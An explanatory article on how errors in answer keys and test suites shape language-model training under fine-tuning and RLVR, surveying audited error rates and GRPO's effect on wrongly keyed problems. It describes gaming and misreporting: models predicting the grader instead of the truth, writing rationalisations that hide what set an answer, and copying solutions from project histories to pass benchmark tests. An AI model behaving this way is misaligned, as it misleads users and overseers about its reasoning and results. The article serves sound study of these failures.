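# Training models against flawed answer keys and the rationalisations it teaches

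## What a model could learn from a wrong answer key

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, after which it only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on model training, gives the example of a model at this stage that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions. Further training teaches the model to answer. Much of that training uses questions with stored answers, which together form an answer key. For programming tasks, the key is usually a set of tests that the model's code must pass.

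*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, reports that an initial review of the training data found incorrect and inconsistent answer keys, and warns that such errors can badly degrade training. The obvious harm is lost accuracy, but a model rewarded for a false answer may also learn to argue for it, and so practise defending whatever its grader will accept. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, describes an older and broader version of this worry, that models trained to imitate people may reproduce people's errors, and models trained to earn high ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect.

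### How training uses the key

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses word by word. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training usually skips the text of the question, so the model learns from the responses. No step checks whether those responses are correct. When they come from an answer key, the model learns to copy what the key contains, whether that is a bare answer or every line of a worked solution, including any mistakes.

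*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a method that trains a model on its own responses. The model writes several complete responses to a question. A checker, which may be a short program or another model, compares each response's final answer with the keyed answer, the one the key marks as right. Responses that match earn a reward, and an update to the model makes responses like them more likely. According to Lambert, RLVR can repeat this process on the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas fine-tuning goes over its examples once or twice.

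Lambert gives an example in which the question asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 and the stored answer is 77. The model writes out its additions and puts 77 in a box, and a simple text search extracts the number regardless of the working before it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on an early and influential reasoning model, describes an accuracy reward that deliberately depends only on the final answer and puts no constraint on the reasoning. The developers also skipped supervised fine-tuning for the first version of the model because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it explored.

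The word "verifiable" in "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" is slightly misleading, because the checker verifies only that an answer agrees with the key. Lambert, who worked on the project that named the method, recalls that the team first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because some tasks, such as programming, have many correct solutions and no single true answer to store.

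A wrong key is an entry whose listed answer is false, so even a perfect checker will reward the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in RLVR, traces them to four places: the reference answers, the step that extracts an answer from the response, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model tamper with the checking. For example, if a checker rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2", the error is in the checker, since the key is correct.

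### One wrong entry

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The six multiples of 15 appear on both lists, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Suppose the answer key lists 53 because its author added 33 and 20 and forgot to subtract the six.

A model in supervised fine-tuning would practise writing 53, perhaps with the author's line "33 + 20 = 53" in front of it. In RLVR the effect depends on what the model happens to try. Say it writes sixteen attempts, the number that DeepSeek-AI used for each question. Fourteen end in 47 and earn nothing. Two end in 53 and earn the reward. One of those two may have overlooked the overlap. The other may have subtracted correctly and then put 53 in the box anyway. An attempt that spent a paragraph defending double-counting would have earned exactly as much, since the checker compares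 one number with another and ignores the rest. (If all sixteen had ended in 47, they would all have scored the same, and the update would have had nothing to favour.)

So the reward is the same for very different behaviour, and the difference lies in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from Pythagoras' theorem, and adds the three lengths to reach 30 cm.

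A model's written reasoning reads like a record of how it got its answer, but it may not be one. Reasoning is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. The standard definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) turns it into instructions for a model to write nothing that misrepresents its reasoning and omit nothing that causally mattered to the answer. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which each step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, and the account should disclose every critical cause. They add a fourth condition, that the reasoning follow sound rules, but immediately relax it because a model's actual reasoning may be unsound.

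A triangle problem shows how a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. If the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. The written steps then no longer explain the answer.

### Five things the entry might teach

The model may learn nothing and keep writing "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" without earning the reward. This is likely if none of its attempts produces 53, and it could also happen if a great many correctly keyed counting problems reinforce the correct method.

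The model may memorise the wrong answer. Its response would then contain a correct derivation, "33 + 20 is 53, and taking away the 6 multiples of 15 leaves 47", followed by a box with 53 in it, because it has learned to give 53 for this question regardless of its working. Repetition makes this easier, and RLVR repeats its questions a lot. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which researchers give a model working with a planted mistake and the model still gives the right answer. Although correct, that answer is just as unfaithful, because it does not follow from the working.

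When the model has learned a mistake, its response is short and calm: "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the answer is 53." The model has stopped subtracting overlaps, and it will make the same mistake when counting multiples of 4 or 5, or pupils who take French or German. The reasoning is wrong but faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for judging chains of thought, likewise has its judges count flawed but genuine reasoning as faithful.

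A rationalisation would read differently: "The word 'or' asks for the numbers on each list. Fifteen qualifies once as a multiple of 3 and again as a multiple of 5, so it counts twice, and the total is 53." Here something other than this argument had already determined the answer, and the model then wrote an argument that reaches 53 and presented it as the reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* calls such an answer "pre-committed". A model that had really come to read "or" this way could write the same sentences, and they would then be a learned mistake. The difference lies in how the model reached 53, which a reader cannot see from the passage.

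Last, the model may learn to predict the key. It can work out 47, and would give 47 in another setting, but the question looks like others from a source that tends to double-count, so it answers 53. It might give this reason ("this problem set usually ignores the overlap") or just write "33 + 20 = 53". On its alignment blog, OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for the general tendency to pursue what a grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. It compares this to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of learning the signs of the disease.

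A model can predict errors in an answer key only if they follow a pattern. If the key's author forgets the overlap in every counting problem, the error is systematic, and a model could learn it from some entries and apply it to others. If a typist enters 74 for 47, the error is random, so a model can memorise it but not predict it. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction for the whole checking process. They call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, because a model can learn to trigger such an error.

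These outcomes can also combine. A model could predict that the key has 53 and then write the paragraph about "or" to justify that answer, which would hide the fact that the answer came from the prediction.

A new question can distinguish between some of the things a model could have learned. For example, how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 4 or 5? The correct answer is 15 + 12 − 3 = 24, and forgetting to subtract the numbers divisible by both gives 27.

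| What the model took from the wrong entry | Its answer when the question comes from the same source | Its answer when the question comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 24 |
| A memorised answer | 24 | 24 |
| A learned mistake | 27 | 27 |
| Predicting the key | 27 | 24 |
| A rationalisation | Whatever something else has settled on | Whatever something else has settled on |

Rationalisation is a way of reaching an answer and isn't tied to any particular one, so nobody can detect it by marking final answers, however many questions they use.

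### The claim in five premises

The claim that wrong keys teach models to argue persuasively for the answer the key marks correct, instead of the true one, is true only if all of the following hold.

1. Keys that developers use in training contain errors that survive checking.
2. Training reinforces the wrong answers.
3. Training also reinforces arguments for those answers, and these arguments are rationalisations, not learned mistakes or memorised answers.
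4. The habit carries over to problems whose keys are right.
5. The arguments convince readers.

Premise 1 is about errors that survive checking because developers do check their answer keys. For *Aryabhata 2*, a strong model solved each question, and a second model judged whether the result matched the key. If the first solution did not match, the solver tried four more times, and one match was enough to keep the entry. *Aryabhata 2* presents this as a way to find bad keys, and it should catch many of them, such as the mistyped 74. It is weaker against 53, because forgetting the overlap is a natural mistake, and the false entry passes if the solver makes it in just one of the four retries. Errors that get through a filter like this will tend to be ones that models also make.

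That bears on premise 2, since RLVR can reinforce 53 only if some attempt reaches it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue theoretically that RLVR favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers. They assume that a correct chain of thought is more likely than an incorrect one to end in the rewarded answer. This is a mild assumption if the key is sound, but when the key lists 53 the reverse holds, because correct reasoning leads to 47 and earns nothing, while every rewarded attempt contains an error. Wen and colleagues do not discuss wrong keys, so this reversal is an inference from their premises, and it applies only to the problem with the wrong entry.

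Premise 3 is the strongest assumption. The reversed incentive favours any unsound reasoning that ends in 53. The simplest is surely to forget the subtraction, which takes fewer words than an argument about the meaning of "or" and requires no concealment. The case for rationalisation would be stronger where no ordinary mistake leads to the keyed answer, or where the model is too capable to make the mistake often. A model that reasons correctly about such a problem can earn the reward only by giving an answer that its own reasoning contradicts. But it can put 53 in the box without arguing for it, so any argument that comes before the answer needs a separate explanation.

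Much of the evidence on this premise comes from related settings. A researcher can put a false hint into a question, like the 32 cm in the triangle problem, and watch a model construct reasoning that leads to it. But the model can read the hint as it writes, whereas a wrong key never appears in the question. The key affects the model through rewards over many rounds of training, and whatever the model learns from it has to persist afterwards. Experiments with hints therefore show that a model can rationalise, but not that training on a wrong key taught it to.

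The difficulty for premise 4 is that honest work is already rewarded on correctly keyed problems. A model that derives 24 is rewarded for it, and if most of the key is sound, that kind of reward is far more common than the kind given for 53. A narrow habit of defending double-counting would lose rewards on these problems and should fade. But a broader habit of working out what the grader will accept and writing towards it would lose nothing, because on a sound key it gives the same answers as honest work.

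On premise 5, RLVR with a simple checker doesn't reward persuasion. The program checks only the boxed answer, so a clumsy argument gets the same reward as a polished one. Any persuasive force would have to be a by-product, perhaps of the model's existing fluency, unless the checker is itself a model that reads the whole response and whose score can be influenced by the argument. Many mathematics teachers would reject the double-counting argument, but a reader who cannot solve the problem may have only the written argument to judge the answer by.

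## How often answer keys are wrong, and in what ways

The first of the five premises is that training keys contain errors that survive checking. It is the easiest to test because an auditor needs only the key and a way to establish the correct answers. Published error rates range from about 1% to more than half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what auditors counted as an error, and only some of those errors reward a model for a false answer.

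### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a wrong reference answer, like the 53 in the counting problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of language models on statistics exams, describes a multiple-choice question whose key gave "neither type of inference" when the correct choice was "population inference".

A key may also list just one of several valid answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, includes a question on metal fatigue that depends on a maximum number of load cycles. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the reference answer is based on ten million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model that chooses one million loses the mark even if its reasoning is faultless.

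Other questions don't give enough information to determine an answer. The same paper describes three physics questions set in imaginary universes whose rules are too vague to settle the result. *From Small to Large* (2026), which tests language models on medical questions, gives an example of a question that refers to a figure missing from the dataset. The key still lists an answer, which a model can match only by guessing or by having seen it before.

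The checker can also be at fault, as when it rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics are almost always right when they accept an answer, but on average accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, that share falls to 35–58%. Accepting a wrong answer is rarer, although one checker in their survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

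Software tests can be too strict or too loose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a training set of tasks from real software projects. The model sees a problem report, called an issue, but not the tests. In one task, the issue calls for a warning about an outdated kind of input without specifying the wording, but the hidden test requires the project's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one batch added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. In another task, a patch passed every test even though it ignored one of the function's settings.

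Some of these errors matter more than others to the claim about rationalisation. False reference answers and tests that accept bad code both reward something false. An overly strict test rewards a correct fix only if it also matches an arbitrary detail, which could teach a model to guess what the graders want but gives it no falsehood to defend. A checker that misses equivalent forms mostly just withholds rewards from correct answers.

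### Patterned errors, and why software misses them

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) gives the most thorough count of patterned errors. The RVL-CDIP dataset holds 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, using written criteria for each category, and a project lead reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about. They judged 10.5% of the labels erroneous: 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% belonged in several. The models trained on these labels are classifiers that write no reasoning, so the audit can show how a patterned error gets into a model but not whether the model would produce reasoning to justify it.

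The errors followed a pattern, with 84% of the relabelled letters turning out to be memos and 87% of the relabelled invoices turning out to be budgets. Random errors would have spread the corrected labels across the other categories. Nearly a third of all pages labelled as letters had a bad label, compared with 1.5% of those labelled as résumés.

Models learn these patterns. The model with the best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP, 98.8%, disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels, but about 3.8% of the dataset's labels name the wrong category when a right one exists. If the test pages have errors at the same rate as the whole dataset, the model must reproduce more than two-thirds of their wrong labels. Memorisation could explain some of this, since about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

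A smaller example gives stronger evidence of a learned pattern. Some pages in the set are placeholders reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of them are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one called all 54 placeholders in the test set advertisements. Eleven of the 54 had other labels, so the classifiers repeated the key's usual error even on pages that the key labelled differently.

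The usual software for finding bad labels also misses patterned errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a method called confident learning to estimate that ten widely used test sets had at least 3.3% wrong labels on average. The method trains a model on labels of the same kind and flags examples where the model's prediction disagrees with the recorded label. Suppose a collection has 100 near-identical memos and a clerk filed five of them as letters. The model learns that such pages are memos, and the software flags the five. If the clerk had filed 80 as letters, the model would learn that such pages are letters, and the software would flag the 20 correct labels.

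Larson and Leach found that models trained on RVL-CDIP were highly confident in the wrong labels, and concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. Their earlier estimate, from a human-reviewed sample of 1,000 training pages per category, was 8.1%, slightly below the 9.0% they found by the same definition when they reviewed all the training pages. They suspect that reviewers notice some patterns only after reading most of a category.

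### Training sets

Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had at least one test that rejects a correct fix. In about half of these cases, the tests required behaviour that the issue never asked for. Others required exact strings, arbitrary design choices or function names that the model had no way to know. The researchers also collected 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks and found that 26% were wrong. This count is conservative because it includes only patches that demonstrably broke something that had worked before, not incomplete fixes.

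For mathematics, the best measurement is of errors made by the checker, which compares responses with the answer key. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a training set of over 250,000 problems. A widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two other language models then compared each of these with the reference answer, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. (The paper's abstract gives this as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones.) The researchers checked 200 of those judged correct by hand and disagreed with one. The wrongful rejections came mainly from differences in language, formatting and notation. Because both models judged against the reference answers, the procedure could not measure how often those answers were false, though it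 incidentally turned up three questions with false reference answers.

Figures for false answers in maths training sets are rougher. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of open-rs, compiled from other maths collections, found "an error rate of 15", presumably per cent. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepVision-103K*, built a set of school maths problems with images and first kept only the 99,000 that a small model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. A stronger model then checked these, and the team dropped 22,000 because the text was garbled, the image did not match the question, or the key differed from the stronger model's answer. They acknowledge that this may have removed some valid hard problems, so the 22% removed is not an error rate. But many of the faulty problems had evidently passed the first filter, which the team attributes to lucky guesses. Outside mathematics,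 *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to incorrect reference queries in BIRD, a set of database questions.

The filter for *Aryabhata 2* accepted about 80% of entries at the first attempt, another 8% after four retries and 4% more after a further sixteen. The remaining 8% is presumably a mix of wrong keys and problems the solver could not do. With that many retries, a wrong key that matches a natural mistake, like the false 53, passes easily. A solver that forgets the overlap in one attempt out of twenty has about a two-in-three chance of producing 53 at least once in 21 independent attempts.

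Errors can also spread by copying. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million problems from RLVR training sets, including the popular DeepScaleR and DAPO-Math, and attributed 99.7% of them to 20 original sources. The paper did not measure error rates, but a false answer in one source could reappear in many sets, so agreement between two sets is weak evidence that a shared answer is correct.

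### Test sets

Test sets usually get closer scrutiny than training sets, so their remaining errors give some idea of what careful screening misses. These errors can also enter training data when test questions do. Huang and colleagues found 36,148 training problems that matched benchmark questions.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but the set still needed a major correction, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that people screened this set of programming tasks partly because many of the original tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later reviewed tasks that models often failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes an automated review of model attempts and failure records for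 SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports the result. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined all of Humanity's Last Exam, including its worked solutions. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the answer key of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the answers of OpenAI's o3 model and examined the disagreements.

| Test set | Audit | Sample | Finding |
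|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | *KisMATH* | 1,000 problems | 11 wrong answers, 9 ambiguous questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 questions | 16 incorrect or unphysical reference answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | *HLE-Verified* | 2,500 questions | 668 verified, 1,143 revised, 689 left uncertain |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Full set | Errors in 42% of problems |
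| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | The 27.6% of tasks that models often failed | At least 59.4% with tests that reject correct solutions |
| SWE-Bench Pro | The Decoder | 731 public tasks | Roughly 30% broken |

These rates are not directly comparable. The 59.4% is a share of tasks chosen because models failed them, and the flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The revisions in *HLE-Verified* include corrections to worked solutions and formatting, so the 16 false answers out of 99 in physics are a better guide to wrong keys, at least in that subject. The GSM8K count may be low because the comparison could not reveal a false answer that o3 also gave.

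According to OpenAI, the best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by July 2026. If roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks may still be passable by honest work. But The Decoder notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories, which would pass even tests that check for requirements the task never stated.

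### Why errors gather among unsolved problems

As models improve, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of their recorded failures, because better models fail fewer sound problems but are still marked wrong when they correctly solve a problem whose key is false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keyed answers are false, and a model solves 90% of the sound problems and matches one of the false answers. It is marked wrong on 95 sound problems and 49 wrongly keyed ones, so about a third of its recorded failures are errors in the key. If a better model solves 98% of the sound problems and also matches one false answer, it fails only 19 sound problems, and the share rises to 72%.

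SWE-Gym shows the same effect. In a sample of 512 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When they added the missing requirement to the issue in some tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven. *RREDCoT* found that almost all of the simple-looking open-rs problems marked "Hard" and lacking a worked solution had wrong answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that image benchmarks built from the failures of earlier models also have a higher share of wrong labels.

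Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many flawed tasks, but mainly ones that would have taught the model nothing, because all its attempts scored the same. Zhang and colleagues counted 142 flawed tasks in the sample of 512. Dropping the never-solved ones would remove 57 of them and keep the other 85, which supplied about a fifth of the batches the model could learn from. Training on audited tasks instead of the original ones raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Dropping the never-solved tasks brought no such gain.

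### When a model disagrees with the key

Many audits start from a disagreement between a model and the key, and the model may be the one that is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right and checked it against the original exam. It confirmed two errors in the key, and the other flagged questions were difficult or depended on an image or another question. Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag labels as possibly wrong, and panels of five crowd workers confirmed only 51% of those as errors.

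Agreement among several models is limited evidence of whether an answer key is right. All twelve models in *From Small to Large* missed the same 107 questions, and in the three published examples they all gave the same answer, which differed from the key's. No clinician had ruled on these questions, so the paper treats them as needing review. Models tend to make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges amount to only about two independent votes. Models can also accept wrong answers in a key. The AI judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

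Coding tasks offer a better way to check whether an answer key is wrong, because an auditor can run the code. Zhang and colleagues had two models from different companies rate every condition in the tests that a fix had to satisfy, without seeing how often anyone solved the task. When either model suspected a condition, each wrote a fix that followed the issue but handled the suspect detail differently, and then ran the tests. The suspicion counted only if the tests rejected one of these fixes. In 374 tasks, mostly where the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

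Running the tests proves that they depend on the detail, but someone still has to decide whether the alternative fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers judged 45 suspect conditions without knowing the models' verdicts. Both found that the issue and the existing code left the matter open in 33 of them, including all eight from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 from tasks that the small model sometimes solved. Counting only the verdicts that both models upheld lowers the share of flawed tasks from 74% to 68% among the never-solved and from 20% to 13% among the sometimes-solved. A model learns mainly from the sometimes-solved tasks, so 13% is the safer estimate of the share of its useful tasks whose tests reject correct work.

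## How a wrong key acts in reinforcement learning, and what it costs in accuracy

The second premise is that training reinforces the false entries that survive checking, since otherwise they would not matter. In RLVR, whether this happens depends on how rewards change the model. Most experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group.

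### One problem, eight attempts

The score is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the counting problem, whose true answer is 47. Six end in 47 and two in 53, but the key lists 53. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each attempt ending in 53 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each ending in 47 gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If the key listed 47, the mean would be 0.75, the standard deviation would be the same, and the advantages would keep their sizes but switch signs.

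| | Advantage of each 47 | Advantage of each 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Key lists 53 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Key lists 47 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

So training on a wrong key is worse than skipping the problem, because it pushes the model away from the correct answer exactly as hard as a correct key would have pushed towards it.

Training also reinforces each attempt that matches the key more strongly when such attempts are rare. If only one attempt in eight ended in 53, its advantage would be 2.65, whereas if seven did, each would have an advantage of 0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces an occasional slip whenever it matches the key.

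GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so it reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. If one of the two successful attempts reads "33 + 20 = 53", each token in that line gets an advantage of 1.73. If the other defends double-counting for a paragraph, each token of the defence gets 1.73 too. If it instead works out 47 correctly and then puts 53 in the box, even the correct subtraction becomes more likely. The kinds of reasoning that produce 53 most often therefore get the most reinforcement.

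A wrong key can reverse the argument by Wen and colleagues that RLVR favours correct reasoning, and the same example shows by how much. In their formula, the average advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ, where p is the share of attempts whose reasoning is sound, α is the share of sound attempts that earn the reward, β is the share of unsound attempts that earn it, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of the two 53s came from forgetting the overlap and the other from correct working with the wrong number in the box, seven of the eight attempts are sound. Only one of those seven earns the reward, and the unsound attempt earns it too. The average advantage of sound reasoning is therefore −0.25, compared with +0.25 under the correct key.

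### Wrong answers that the model never gives

If none of the eight attempts ends in 53, every reward is zero and so equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build their account of wrong keys on this fact in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They call a wrong entry inactive if the model has no chance of producing the keyed answer, in which case the entry only wastes computation. They call it active if the model has some chance of producing that answer, because the entry then trains the model towards the wrong answer.

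Strictly speaking, almost every wrong key is active, because a language model gives nearly any short answer some tiny probability. In practice, whether a key is active depends on how often the model produces the key's answer. A model that answers 53 a quarter of the time has a 90% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. One that answers 53 only 1% of the time has an 8% chance, but RLVR repeats the same problems, and over 50 rounds of eight attempts the chance would rise to 98%. Checks like the one for *Aryabhata 2*, which kept an entry if a solver could reproduce its answer, remove many inactive wrong keys but leave the active ones in place.

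Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 maths problems. They replaced the true answer with text the model was unlikely to write for inactive entries, and with a wrong answer the model had just given for active ones. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Share of wrong keys | Accuracy with inactive wrong keys | Accuracy with active wrong keys |
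|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the entries were inactive, the model still learned a good deal from the 80 sound ones, but when 90% were active it ended up worse than it had started. The gaps in the middle of the table are small and may be noise, since the paper gives one score per setting without a measure of spread. The difference was more consistent on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where active entries lowered scores by 4 to 8 points more than inactive ones at shares up to 70%, and by 26 points more at 90%.

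The active condition was probably harsher than a real wrong key. A wrong answer stored in a key is fixed, so it stops affecting training once the model no longer makes that mistake. Yang and colleagues drew their false answers from whatever the model was getting wrong at the time, so training kept rewarding its mistakes even as they changed.

### Why correct answers can gain anyway

In the run with 50% active entries, the model's most common answer to the wrongly keyed problems became more accurate early in training, even though the key penalised the correct answer to every one. Accuracy on these problems and on the correctly keyed ones rose together to just over 60%. Later, accuracy on the wrongly keyed problems fell behind.

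The theorem that Yang and colleagues offer for this rests on spillover between problems. All problems share one set of model parameters, so learning to subtract the overlap on a correctly keyed problem also makes 47 more likely on the wrongly keyed one. Let ρ be the share of wrong keys, G_c and G_n the average size of the advantages on soundly and wrongly keyed problems, and γ the strength of the spillover. The truth gains on the keyed answer when

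γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n

and this holds as long as ρ is below a threshold:

ρ < γG_c ÷ (γG_c + G_n)

If the advantages are equal in size, the threshold is γ ÷ (1 + γ). When spillover is as strong as the direct push (γ = 1), correct answers can become more likely until half the key is wrong. The limit falls to 20% when spillover is a quarter as strong, and to 9% when it is a tenth as strong. According to a companion theorem, false answers take over above the threshold.

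The result applies only to early training and requires enough attempts per problem that chance does not obscure the trend. It also assumes that the model starts out favouring the true answer. It does in the counting example, where 47 outnumbers 53 by six to two, but not when the model shares the key author's misconception. In that case, the true answer may become more common without ever overtaking the wrong one.

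The formula also doesn't account for wrong keys that share the same error. If the key's author forgot the overlap in every counting problem, each false entry would teach the same wrong method, and spillover would strengthen that method as well as the correct one. Systematic errors would presumably lower the threshold, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Random mistakes by the checker

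A checker that makes occasional mistakes is a much milder problem than a wrong key. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, and these mistakes are random, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong answer earns *a*. Right answers therefore still earn more reward whenever *a* + *b* is less than 1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition by treating training as a kind of natural selection among ways of reasoning. Checker noise mainly slows learning when *a* + *b* is below 1, but reverses it when the sum is above 1.

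This explains an otherwise surprising result. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) deliberately reversed 40% of the checker's verdicts while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the verdicts were right. Here *a* and *b* are both 0.4, so a right answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, which is a clear signal over thousands of attempts.

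With a wrong key, 47 always earns nothing and 53 always earns the full reward, so *a* and *b* are both 1 for those two answers. More attempts average out random mistakes, but they make the push from a wrong key more reliable. An overall error rate doesn't show this difference. A key with 10% false entries may look like a checker that is right 90% of the time, well inside the safe region, but each false entry consistently trains the model towards the wrong answer.

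In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang object to the experiment by Lv and colleagues on the grounds that checkers in real RLVR are usually fixed rules that return the same verdict each time.

### How wrong were the wrong answers?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on answers chosen to be false, so random noise cannot explain their result. They had the model answer each training problem 64 times and took its most common answer. They kept only the problems where that answer disagreed with the original key, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

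| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The supposedly false answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggested two reasons why false answers might help. Many of the false answers were close to the truth, so the reasoning behind them was mostly right. The model also had to finish its work and state an answer that the checker could read to earn any reward, which is a useful habit in itself.

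Zhu and Kang found a simpler reason: some of the answers labelled false were correct. They checked 20 random entries from the same data and judged eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed that two expressions were equal. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the answers labelled false with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent forms. People then checked samples of GPT-5's judgements and found no mistakes in the last sample of 100. The process removed 16.4% of the entries and left 12,769. In the first sample, 40% were correct, so either that small sample was unrepresentative or some correct answers are still in the data.

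Zhu and Kang then trained the same model on the remaining entries. It scored 9 points lower than a model trained on correct answers on MATH-500, 10 points lower on AIME (a harder school competition), and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another competition set. Compared with a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, it scored about the same or up to 5.6 points lower. The gain that had seemed to come from false answers, beyond the gain from good formatting, disappeared.

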